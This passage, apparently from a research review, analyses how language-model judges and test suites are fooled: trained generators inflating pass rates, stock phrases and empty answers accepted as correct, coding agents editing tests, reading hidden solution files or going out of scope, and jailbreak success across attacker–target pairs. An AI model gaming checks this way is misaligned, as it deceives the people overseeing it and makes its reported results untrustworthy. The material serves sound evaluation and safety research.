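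The form of the reward may partly explain the contrast with Wang's results. A program either passes the tests or fails, so a wrong program that passes earns as much as a correct one. The reward therefore doesn't favour the wrong program unless every passing program in its group is wrong, which happened in 12–14% of the groups with at least one pass. Wang's judges gave graded scores, so more convincing mistakes earned more, and training could steadily make mistakes more convincing.

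A pass-or-fail reward does not prevent exploitation when the same trick works across problems. The judges used by Lyu and colleagues also accepted or rejected answers, but a bracket that passes on one problem often passes on the next, so each reward reinforces the same behaviour. By contrast, the coding errors in Zhang's runs were specific to their tasks, and even on the task with the most persistent false positives, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. No experiment has yet varied the form of the reward and the generality of the error separately, so it remains unclear which kept exploitation from growing in Zhang's runs.

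## Re-scoring the same answers with different judges

When a generator trains against a judge, the judge's verdicts shape the answers it later scores, so a high false-positive rate at the end of the run depends on both models. Researchers can separate the two models' effects by saving the answers and re-scoring them. If several judges score the same wrong answers, any difference between their false-positive rates must come from the judges. Researchers can also use one frozen judge to score wrong answers from before and after training, in which case any change in the rate must come from the answers.

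"The judge" here means the model, its instructions and its pass mark. The judge that supplied the reward also influenced the answers. Re-scoring them with other judges can show whether the generator learned to satisfy only that judge or to make mistakes that many judges accept as correct.

### Self-play with an exact-match control

Zhou re-scored answers from *self-play*, in which one model both writes the answers and judges them. In each round, Qwen3-4B answered 128 school maths questions four times each and scored its own answers without seeing the reference. It was then trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which made accepted answers more likely relative to rejected answers to the same question. This produced the rise in pass rate reported earlier, from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed near 0.20. In runs of five rounds, the pass rate held near 0.9 and accuracy still did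 not measurably improve.

Rewarding the judge's approval inflated the pass rate. Extra practice on maths questions might also raise it by making a model's mistakes tidier, so Zhou's control run kept DPO and the extra practice but rewarded exact matches with the reference answer instead. Rewarding the judge's approval raised the pass rate by 14 percentage points and left accuracy flat. Rewarding exact matches raised accuracy by about 3 points and changed the gap between pass rate and accuracy by less than 1 point.

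After training, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average, so the generator had not simply learned to write more. These answers were well-organized solutions with faulty arithmetic.

### Five judges, before and after training

Zhou then gave the generator's wrong answers to five judges from three model families. In the table, "lead" is the share of correct answers that a judge accepted minus the share of wrong answers it accepted, so a judge that cannot tell them apart has a lead of zero.

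| Judge | FPR before training | FPR after training | Lead before | Lead after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (supplied the reward) | 0.651 | 0.906 | 0.313 | 0.059 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.585 | 0.833 | 0.360 | 0.102 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.569 | 0.766 | 0.377 | 0.165 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 | 0.568 | 0.270 | 0.082 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.764 | 0.918 | 0.207 | 0.051 |

All five judges accepted more errors after training, although four of them had played no part in it.

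The ten false-positive rates form a grid of judge by stage of training. Zhou did not decompose the variation in these rates, so the shares below are a new calculation using the two-way method described earlier. The judge accounts for 54% of the variation, the stage of training for 41%, and interaction plus noise for 5%. The judges' rates started at quite different levels, but all moved in the same direction with training.

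Llama-3.1-8B contributes much of that 54%. Without it, the judge's share falls to 27% and the training stage's share rises to 70%. Llama was strict with right and wrong answers alike. It accepted 75% of correct answers before training and only 65% afterwards, while the other four judges accepted at least 93% at both stages. Its false-positive rate rose so little partly because it was stricter with the post-training answers in general.

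Decomposing the variation in the lead, instead of the false-positive rate, adjusts for such differences in strictness. The stage of training then accounts for 81% of the variation, the judge for 17% and the rest for 3%. So the judges differed mainly in how readily they accepted any answer, right or wrong, and training damaged the ability of all five to tell right answers from wrong ones.

In Wang's training grid, the judge accounted for 96% of the variation and the generator for only 1%. This is compatible with the re-scoring result because Wang compared two sizes of generator after training, while re-scoring compares one generator's answers before and after training. A generator's size may matter little even if its training matters a great deal. The judge's share in Wang's grid also includes each judge's influence on training, which re-scoring leaves out.

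### How far exploits transfer

Zhou repeated the self-play experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both generator and judge. In three of five runs, the pass rate rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86% with no gain in accuracy. It did not rise in the other two, although the runs differed only in random seed. Qwen3-4B then re-scored the answers from three of the runs. Its false-positive rate rose from 35% before training to 62% and 64% in two inflated runs, but fell to 31% in a run without inflation. Since all three generators had been trained the same way, Qwen3-4B was evidently responding to something that only the generators in the inflated runs had learned.

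Wang found much less transfer when Llama-3.2-3B re-scored wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen2.5 judges during training. Transfer was measured by the fooled fraction, where zero means no change from the start of training. For errors found against the weakest judge, Qwen-1.5B, the fraction was 0.05 with the smaller generator and −0.18 with the larger one, meaning that the Llama judge accepted the larger generator's errors less often than its original ones. Errors found against the 3B and 7B judges transferred better, with values from 0.07 to 0.36, though some of the answers that had fooled the 7B judge were correct and had been misread in the gold labeling.

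Exploits learned against a weak judge also transferred poorly to other judges in an experiment with longer answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter generator to answer medical and science questions. During training, the judge checked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same rubrics to the same answers, so any disagreement with the training judge had to come from the judges.

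Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured what share of them the whole panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the more accurate gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Changing the generator had far less effect than changing the judge. When GPT-4o-mini judged medical answers, generators with 14 and 32 billion parameters produced almost the same rise as the 7-billion one.

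But a panel of judges cannot reveal an error that all its members share. Even when the generator was trained with the stronger judge, judges that used the rubrics preferred its answers, while judges without rubrics preferred the original model's. The trained generator's answers covered more of the points listed in the rubrics but were less accurate, concise and relevant. This error came from the rubrics, so it could affect every judge that used them.

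These results suggest that exploits found against a discerning judge transfer better than those found against a weak one. The generator that Liu and colleagues trained with a reasoning judge also fooled two much larger models, while generators trained with direct-scoring judges did not fool the gold model. This may be because a weak judge rewards mistakes that any careful reader would catch, while a better judge rewards only the more plausible ones. Wang found about the same number of arithmetic slips among the errors accepted by each of the three Qwen judges (10, 12 and 9 out of 40). The weaker judges should have accepted more of them if missing such slips were the main reason they are exploitable. Zhou's result does not fit the transfer pattern neatly, because Qwen3-4B accepted 65% of errors before training and the exploits still transferred. The studies used different tasks and training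 methods, and none of them re-scored every set of trained answers with every training judge.

### Why voting cannot remove a shared error

If judges had different weaknesses, a panel that accepts an answer only when all its members do should be hard to fool. Zhou built such a panel from Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. In the run shown in the table, it accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards. Over three runs, the average after training was 65%. The Llama judge alone accepted 57% in the first of these runs, so the other two judges rejected almost none of the wrong answers that it accepted.

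Using the panel as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers accepted by all three judges from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a Qwen3-14B judge that had no part in the reward also rose, from 56% to 85%.

Zhou gives a theorem to explain why voting fails. It rests on four assumptions:

- Every judge responds to one shared signal s, which is how plausible a wrong answer looks.
- Judge i accepts with probability qᵢ(s), which never falls as s rises.
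- For answers with the same s, the judges' verdicts are independent.
- An extra vote to accept never causes the panel to reject, and the panel always accepts when all its members do.

Majority voting, unanimity and most weighted votes satisfy the last condition. Under these assumptions, the panel's own probability of accepting a wrong answer never falls as s rises, and it is at least

q₁(s) × q₂(s) × … × qₙ(s)

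To prove this, we can give each judge a random number between 0 and 1 and have the judge accept whenever that number is at most qᵢ(s). Raising s can turn a judge's rejection into an acceptance but never the reverse, so it cannot turn the panel's acceptance into a rejection. The product is the probability that all the judges accept, and the panel must accept when they all do.

Suppose three judges each independently accept a moderately plausible error 60% of the time. A unanimous panel accepts it only 22% of the time. If training makes the error so plausible that each judge accepts it 95% of the time, a unanimous panel accepts it 86% of the time and a majority vote 99%. The theorem therefore rules out protection from voting only where every judge is already likely to be fooled, and voting can still help with ordinary errors.

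The theorem's result depends on whether judges share a single signal. Zhou found positive correlations of 0.29 to 0.38 between the three judges' acceptances of wrong answers after training. All three accepted 581 of these answers (55%), compared with about 497 (47%) if they had erred independently. This supports the assumption, but it also shows that correlation was only a small part of the problem, since even an independent panel would have accepted nearly half of the errors. Before training, the panel accepted 44% of wrong answers, compared with 24% if the judges had erred independently. The excess due to shared errors thus fell from 20 percentage points to 8, while the panel became easier to fool. This is consistent with the theorem, because once most errors look plausible to every judge, the errors differ less in plausibility and the shared signal produces less excess agreement.

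Judges' errors are also strongly correlated in experiments without optimized answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related, and used the majority of 100 human labels as the reference. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges by the formula given earlier. Better ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, even with access to the reference labels. Some items are ambiguous enough to divide human readers, though, so a model that disagrees with the majority is not always clearly wrong.

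Other evidence counts against a *single* signal. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.56 between GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies, but only 0.07 between a frontier model and a smaller open-weight one. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier judges doubled the equivalent number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. The extra independence had limited value, since the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone.

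Wang's negative transfer result contradicts the assumption more directly. The Llama judge accepted fewer of the errors that the larger generator had developed against Qwen-1.5B. If training had raised one signal that every judge follows, no judge's false-positive rate could have fallen. Zhou's theorem therefore describes exploits that look plausible to every judge well, but it doesn't describe all exploits.

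### Making the judge answer first

The theorem does not cover a judge that gets its evidence in another way. Zhou tested a procedure that Gozel (2026) calls *commit-first judging* in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*. The judge can see the submitted answer but must write down its own answer before comparing the two, and it accepts the submitted answer only if they match.

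With this procedure, Qwen3-4B's false-positive rate on the trained generator's answers was 0.012, compared with 0.719 when it was instructed to recompute. The model and the submitted answers were the same in both cases, so the judging procedure accounts for the whole difference. A Llama-3.1-8B judge improved similarly, to a false-positive rate of 0.035.

The false-positive rate should be low, because the limit derived earlier is the judge's own error rate. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems when it could not see a submitted answer, so the limit here was about 0.07. The actual rate was lower because two models that both fail a problem often give different wrong answers. The calculation assumes that seeing the submitted answer does not influence the judge's own answer. Zhou checked this assumption by hiding the submitted answer until the judge had finished, and the false-positive rate was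 again about 0.01.

Zhou concludes that committing to an answer makes the difference. The comparison may not completely isolate that effect, because commit-first judging also replaces a score with an exact match. The ordinary judge also had to reply with a short structured verdict of at most 256 tokens (word fragments), and the instruction to recompute was added to the same prompt, so the judge may have had little room to work the problem out.

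The procedure also worked as a training reward. In Zhou's runs, a judge that solved each problem without seeing the submitted answer accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three seeds. This reward prevented the inflation, but the generator's accuracy at maths stayed flat.

#### When the judge cannot solve the task

The limit is useful only if the judge is good at the task, as Zhou showed with programs. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and a judge picked the best from a sample of them. This *best-of-N* selection optimizes for the judge's approval without any training. As the sample grew from 1 program to 16, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the hidden-test pass rate for the chosen programs rose from 0.20 to 0.59. The share that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

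Because the 1,920 programs were fixed, Zhou could re-score them with other judges. With 16 programs to choose from, the gap was 0.38 for Qwen3-8B and 0.52 for Gemma-3-12B. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was −0.11 under strict instructions and +0.72 under lenient ones. Changing only Llama's instructions made a larger difference than switching between the other judges.

Committing to a solution first reduced Qwen3-8B's gap from 0.38 to 0.23, and Qwen3-14B did no better. For Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap increased from 0.59 to 0.64. Even a capable judge did not eliminate the gap, perhaps because two correct programs can look different. The judge therefore cannot just check for an exact match, as it can with a number.

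Gozel found the same weakness in much stronger models. In each run, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 programs in a search that kept the highest-scoring ones. Half of the score came from Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge and half from visible tests. Hidden tests served as the gold label. The table shows how many programs in each of two runs scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed the hidden tests.

| Task | Ordinary judging | Commit-first judging |
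|---|---|---|
| **Merging overlapping intervals** | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| **Reading durations from text** | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

On the second task, the judge's own solution wrongly accepted malformed input and passed only two-thirds of the hidden tests. In one of the commit-first runs, the search reproduced this mistake, and the programs ended with exactly the same score on those tests.

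A larger judge was not necessarily safer. With ordinary judging on the interval task, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 gave high scores to 4 faulty programs out of 96. When Gozel asked each judge to solve that task three times, Haiku succeeded every time and Opus only once. Opus's perfect commit-first result may therefore have depended on which solution it happened to commit to. Each judge also guided its own search, so the two judges scored different programs, whereas Zhou's re-scoring held the programs constant.

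Commit-first judging was not yet standard practice in September 2026. Gozel examined 24 default judge configurations in eight popular evaluation packages and found none that used it. Nine had the judge work through the problem with the submitted answer already in view, under an instruction much like the one that left the judge's false-positive rate at 0.719 in Zhou's experiment.

### Answers with no content

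A simpler way to isolate the judge is to submit text that contains no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave a range of judges the same ten responses, each either blank or just a punctuation mark or stock opening phrase. The judges could see the reference answer, so they only had to notice that the response did not match it. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted these responses, averaged over all ten.

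| Judge | School maths | Competition maths | Average over five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 83.4% | 89.1% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6% | 54.0% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 21.5% | 3.6% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8% | 3.9% | 12.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 4.7% | 28.2% | 12.4% |
| o1 | 17.6% | 0.4% | 6.0% |

The generator's skill can't explain these differences. The judges' ranking also varied with the problems, since Claude 4 Sonnet was the most resistant of the six on school maths but fourth on competition maths. An average can hide a serious flaw. One specialized verifier accepted 10% of the responses overall but accepted one particular response on 87% of the competition problems.

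Accuracy on ordinary answers was again a poor predictor of robustness. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human markers more closely than Qwen2.5-7B did, yet it accepted empty responses five times as often. The 7B and 14B Qwen2.5 models had low false-positive rates and agreed well with human markers, while the 32B and 72B models had higher false-positive rates.

The flaw also depended on what the judge could read. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question and left only the response and the reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B's rate on school maths fell from 87.6% to zero. Perhaps the question had prompted the judge to solve the problem itself and compare its own solution, instead of the response, with the reference. The researchers also added 20,000 opening sentences, labelled as wrong, to a judge's training data. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted almost none of the test responses and still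 agreed closely with human markers.

Some newer judges are much more resistant. Lyu and colleagues tried 14 tricks of this kind on Qwen3.8-27B, which accepted one of them on 1.5% of problems, another on 0.4%, and the rest never. But a judge's acceptance rates alone do not determine what a generator will exploit, and Lyu and colleagues confirmed this by blocking tricks during training. In two runs, they made the judge reject the trick it had been accepting most often, and the trick that had taken hold first before the change still did so. In two others, they blocked the trick that had taken hold first, and a different one replaced it with a delay of only 10 to 20 steps.

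## Coding and agent tasks with exploitable tests

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and edit programs while it works on a task. Its judge is usually a set of tests, along with the files and permissions around them. The agent can therefore get an undeserved pass in ways that a model writing a maths answer can't. For example, it may be able to change the tests or open a file that contains the solution.

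How often an agent does this depends partly on *opportunity*, meaning whether the task contains a weakness that could earn such a pass, and partly on *propensity*, the model's tendency to use a weakness it has found. For tasks that do contain a weakness,

exploit rate = P(model finds it) × P(model uses it, once found) × P(tests accept the result)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the tests accept every attempted exploit. A strong model that finds 80% of the weaknesses and exploits 5% of those has an exploit rate of 4%. A weaker model that finds 20% and exploits half of those has a rate of 10%. The stronger model finds more weaknesses but exploits fewer, so we cannot infer a model's propensity to exploit from its capability.

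Most studies of agents report how often a model "cheats". Some count attempts that the tests rejected, which are not exploits in the sense used so far.

### Different models in the same scenarios

The security company Gray Swan gave 20 models the same 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, and recorded the share of runs in which each model's agent cheated. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%. Cheating here includes reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. For example, one agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file that another team was still using.

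Every model had the same opportunities, so the nearly 80-fold difference between the lowest and highest rates is a large generator effect. But Gray Swan did not run the models against a second version of the scenarios with stricter checks or fewer permissions, so the results don't measure how much the evaluator matters. Better-protected scenarios might bring the rates of all 20 models close to zero, or they might stop only some of the models.

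The generator effect also combines a model's ability to find shortcuts with its tendency to use them. A model with a low cheating rate may have left shortcuts alone or overlooked them. An average over 25 scenarios also doesn't show whether Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated about 63% of the time in each one, or always in some and never in others.

In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on cybersecurity tasks. It counted going outside a task's scope or breaking an explicit rule as an attempt to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, over 475 runs per model. AISI found no clear trend with capability and concluded that training methods strongly influence the behaviour. An automated monitor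 identified the attempts and probably missed some, so the true rates may be higher.

A configuration mistake made one of AISI's tasks impossible to solve. The model under test tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems by running code on an outside service, but their security blocked it. A count of successful exploits would not have included this attempt.

### Tasks that only cheating can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) deliberately altered the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, and told agents to follow the instructions. The "one-off" version changes one expected result, and the "conflicting" version adds a test that contradicts an existing one. A program can pass only by violating the instructions, so the pass rate is also the cheating rate and no separate gold label is necessary.

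Cheating varied widely by task type. On the one-off version, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks that involved fixing real software projects but only 2.9% of self-contained programming problems. The next table shows the results on the conflicting version when Zhong and colleagues changed one thing and kept the model and tests the same.

| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
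| Loose to strict instructions, self-contained problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Loose to strict instructions, self-contained problems | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Loose to strict instructions, software projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Loose to strict instructions, software projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and ask for human help, software projects | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for human help, software projects | o3 | 49% | 12% |

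The strictest instructions, which told the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test, nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on self-contained problems. They made much less difference on software projects, where giving the model the option to stop and ask for help worked far better. That option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, so a safeguard's benefit depends on the model.

Changing a model's access to the tests changes its opportunity to cheat. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. The drop in cheating does not show that the models had become more honest, because a model can hardly deliberately target a contradiction it cannot see.

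Read-only tests restored the agents' performance on the original tasks and still prevented some cheating. They helped most with models like Claude Opus 4.1, because more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder was test editing. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, many of which still worked. The generator and judge therefore interact, since removing write access blocks an exploit that some models rely on much more than others.

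More capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Models also cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easier. Zhong and colleagues suggest that on a hard task an agent may need to understand much of the software even to cheat. Because the tasks were impossible to pass honestly, the models probably cheated more than they would on solvable tasks.

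### Five models under five instructions

A newer benchmark leaves the tasks solvable and plants the opportunity in each one. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, put a folder with the reference solution and the tests into 89 command-line tasks. Monitoring software recorded whether the agent accessed those files. Five models attempted every task under five different instructions, with these rates of access:

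| Model | No instruction | Avoid any vulnerability | Avoid an information leak | Do not open solution or test files | Do not read this folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35% | 16% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 25% | 6% | 3% | 5% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 12% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 17% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 60% | 52% | 7% | 16% |

The models could access the files in all 25 cells, so the differences in rates reflect their behavior rather than their access. In a two-way decomposition of these rates, another new calculation, the instruction accounts for about half of the variation, the model for a third, and interaction plus noise for a sixth. This split depends heavily on Gemini. Without it, the instruction accounts for 89% and the model for 7%.

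Gemini's rise from 48% to 60% after a general warning could be chance, since each cell has fewer than 90 runs. Chance is much less likely to explain its 52% after the warning about a leak, because no other model exceeded 6%. The differences between models may also come partly from the agent programs they ran in. The Claude, GPT and Gemini models each ran in their developer's own program, while the other two shared a different one.

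Opening a file is also weaker evidence of cheating than passing an impossible test. In one run without an added instruction, Claude Opus 5 read the reference solution, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without it. The benchmark counts this run the same as one where an agent silently copies the solution.

Roth and colleagues then ran all the models except Gemini on two other benchmarks, *ImpossibleBench* and EvilGenie. These four models cheated on 78–100% of *ImpossibleBench* tasks but on at most 2% of EvilGenie tasks. Their cheating rates depended far more on the benchmark than on the model. The models' ranking also changed between benchmarks. GLM-5.2 cheated most often with the planted folder and least often on *ImpossibleBench*. The benchmarks differ in their opportunities to cheat, their instructions and what they count as cheating, so it is unclear from this comparison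 which of these made the difference.

Agents also respond to the verdicts that other agents receive. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When Vaid changed only the label on the cheat from "accepted" to "rejected", most agents still copied it. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% cheated.

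The effect carried over to a new problem with no record of earlier work, on which 70% of agents cheated again if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. A lenient judge can therefore make agents that see its verdicts more likely to cheat, even without training. In such a system, the judge causes part of the apparent generator effect.

### Finding an exploit and using it

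A benchmark can separate finding a weakness from using it by telling the model where the weakness is. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) did this with the word-guessing game Wordle in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. They put the answer in a file and made the answer harder to reach over six levels. At the easiest level the instructions gave the file's location, and at the hardest the file was encrypted and surrounded by decoys.

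Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 opened the file in every run when they knew where it was, and never when they had to find it. A benchmark that tested them only with the file hidden would have missed this behavior. The other three models opened the file less often as it became harder to reach, but their rates fell more gradually.

Running both conditions gives a rough estimate of each factor. If a model opens the file in 60% of runs when it knows the location and in 15% when it must search, it finds the file in about a quarter of the search runs. This assumes the model is equally willing to use the file in both conditions, which may be wrong, because a model may take being told the location as permission. A model may also fail to find the file because it never looks, which could itself be a sign of restraint.

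A single exploit rate is a poor summary of a model's propensity to exploit, even when every model has the same opportunities. Roth and colleagues gave 12 models 21 games with four kinds of exploit: a hidden answer, a bug in the game, an opponent's private instructions, and a way to tamper with what the opponent sees. In a new two-way decomposition of the 48 published rates, the kind of exploit accounts for 39% of the variation, the model for 14%, and interaction plus noise for 47%. Each rate comes from at least 25 runs, so noise should explain less than half of that 47%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate for bugs, 8% against an average of 35%, but it tampered with what the opponent saw in 31% of runs. No other model did so in more than 6%.

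In the same games, exploitation was only loosely related to ability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 58% of the games in which it did not use an exploit, and Gemma 4 31B won 40%, but their average exploit rates were almost the same, at 9.5% and 9.0%.

Researchers can measure opportunity by raising propensity as far as possible. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit in which three frontier models were explicitly told to pass 1,860 command-line tasks without solving them. They found exploits in 409 tasks, or 22%. This is a lower limit on the share of exploitable tasks, because a better attacker might find more. It also does not predict how often a model would exploit those tasks without being told to.

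The opportunity to cheat can greatly affect results even when nobody asks a model to do so. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report on systems that improve their own prompts, describes agents that passed every case by reading a stored answer key. Their true success rate was 68%. Each evaluation had at most 100 cases, but the 32-point gap is too large to attribute to ordinary variation between runs.

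### Attempts and successful exploits

The last factor in the formula is whether the tests accept the result. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) measured attempts and successes separately for a coding model rewarded for passing tests. In a second version of the training, a monitor reviewed the agent's actions and penalized suspicious ones, such as looking up the original fix. The table shows attempts and successes as shares of all runs on three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems.

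| Benchmark | Attempted, no monitor | Attempted and passed, no monitor | Attempted, with monitor | Attempted and passed, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 51.5% | 41.4% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Multilingual | 31.2% | 23.8% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Pro | 30.6% | 20.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

When the model had trained without the monitor, an average of about three-quarters of the runs with an attempted exploit passed, though some might have passed anyway. Training with the monitor nearly eliminated these attempts, and the share of runs that passed without one rose from 40% to 61%. Both models faced the same benchmark tests, so the improvement comes from a change in the generator, caused by a change in its training reward.

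However, the monitor also determined what counted as an attempt. If training taught the model to cheat in ways that the monitor missed, those runs would count as honest successes. The Qwen Team regularly searched for new forms of cheating and updated the monitor, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

Attempts to exploit tests do not always help an agent pass. On the training tasks, after the Qwen Team had closed several known leaks, 60% of all runs passed, compared with 47% of runs in which the agent tampered with the tests and 72% of runs in which it retrieved an existing solution. The low figure for tampering may mean that the protections worked, or that agents tampered mainly when a task was too hard for them. *BenchShield* (2026) found reward hacking in 314 of 456 agent runs. Its annotators also identified attempts to use a weakness that the tests did not have, which show that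 an agent can have a propensity to exploit tests even when it has no opportunity to do so.

A faulty program can also pass when the agent never tried to cheat. *SpecBench* reports few deliberate exploits, such as a program that stored answers instead of solving the task and scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. Far more of the gap between visible and hidden scores came from programs whose features worked separately but not together. These are ordinary false positives, like those in Zhang's training runs with leaky tests, so the gap is a poor measure of an agent's propensity to cheat.

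Some coding tasks need a judge to assess qualities that tests don't, such as whether a web page looks right and responds properly. *The Verification Horizon* compares three such judges as training rewards. Two relied on fixed evidence such as screenshots or source code, and the third operated each page in a browser and scored what happened. With the fixed-evidence judges, the generator learned to write longer and longer code to raise its score. With the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and scores on test tasks were higher. Because the judge is what changed, the growth in length is an evaluator effect.

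Checking whether judges agreed with each other might not have revealed the problem. In a separate test, the Qwen Team had judges use screenshots and source code to score eight models on 671 web tasks. Changing the judge's instructions didn't change the ranking of the models, and two judge models produced nearly identical rankings. Yet the judges matched human choices in only 34–41% of comparisons between two pages.

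## Attacker–target grids in jailbreak research

Jailbreak researchers have tested the gap account on far more models than Wang's two generators. Panfilov and colleagues formed more than 600 pairs from 22 attackers and 29 targets. The attackers were open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, which also served as targets alongside closed models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. A classifier that comes with HarmBench did the final grading and took no part in the attacks. An attack on a request counted as successful if this classifier flagged at least one reply. The study used four automated attack methods, and a pair's success rate is the highest that any of them reached.

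Panfilov and colleagues measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from physics to law. An attacker's average success over all targets rose roughly linearly with its MMLU-Pro score, with a rank correlation above 0.84. They rated each target by the highest success rate any attacker achieved against it, because one strong attacker is enough to break a system. This rate fell slowly as the target's MMLU-Pro score approached 0.62, the score of the best attacker, and steeply beyond that. The fitted curve has an R² of 0.83 excluding four early Llama models, which were much more robust than their scores predicted.

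A maximum is a less reliable summary than an average because taking the highest of up to 88 rates (22 attackers times four methods) selects for lucky runs and grading errors as well as real weaknesses. The steep part of the curve also comes almost entirely from closed models, whose safety training may differ from that of open models.

### Predicting success from the gap

For each target, Panfilov and colleagues fitted a line to the results of all its attackers:

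logit(success rate) = k × gap + b

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

The slope k measures how quickly success rises with the gap, and b is the log-odds of success when the two scores are equal.

For Mistral-Small-24B, which scored 0.57 on the exam, the published fit has k = 1.85 and b = 1.81. An attacker based on Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.46, so the gap in log-odds is −0.16 − 0.28 = −0.44. The predicted log-odds of success are 1.85 × (−0.44) + 1.81, or about 1.0, which is a success rate of 73%. An attacker based on Vicuna-7B scored 0.21, so the gap is −1.61 and the predicted success rate is 24%.

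These lines fit fairly well, with an average R² of about 0.64 on the logit scale. But a good fit for one target doesn't show whether the target's ability matters. The target's score is the same for every point on the line, so the gap is the attacker's logit score minus a constant. Replacing Mistral-Small's 0.57 with any other number would change b but not the predictions or R².

### Testing the gap account across targets

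The effect of the target's ability can be tested only by comparing the lines fitted to different targets. If the gap between attacker and target scores alone determined success, all targets would have roughly the same k and b. In the published fits, b ranges from −4.15 for Llama-2-7B to 2.98 for Qwen2.5-32B, which implies success rates of 1.6% and 95% when attacker and target scores are equal. Without the four early Llama models, the rates still range from 18% to 95%.

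Llama-2-70B and Qwen2.5-3B both scored 0.33 on the exam, so an attacker that scored 0.60 has the same log-odds gap of 1.11 to each. However, the fits predict a 13% success rate against the Llama model and 98% against the Qwen model.

The next table applies the published fits to a single hypothetical attacker with a score of 0.50. This is a new calculation.

| Target | Target's exam score | Gap | Predicted success |
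|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.16 | 1.66 | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.45 | 0.20 | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.63 | −0.53 | 85% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.17 | 1.59 | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 0.36 | 52% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.60 | −0.41 | 65% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.21 | 1.32 | 7% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.33 | 0.71 | 10% |

The gap falls by 2 between Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.3-70B. With a typical slope of 1.5, the odds of success should fall about twentyfold, but they hardly change.

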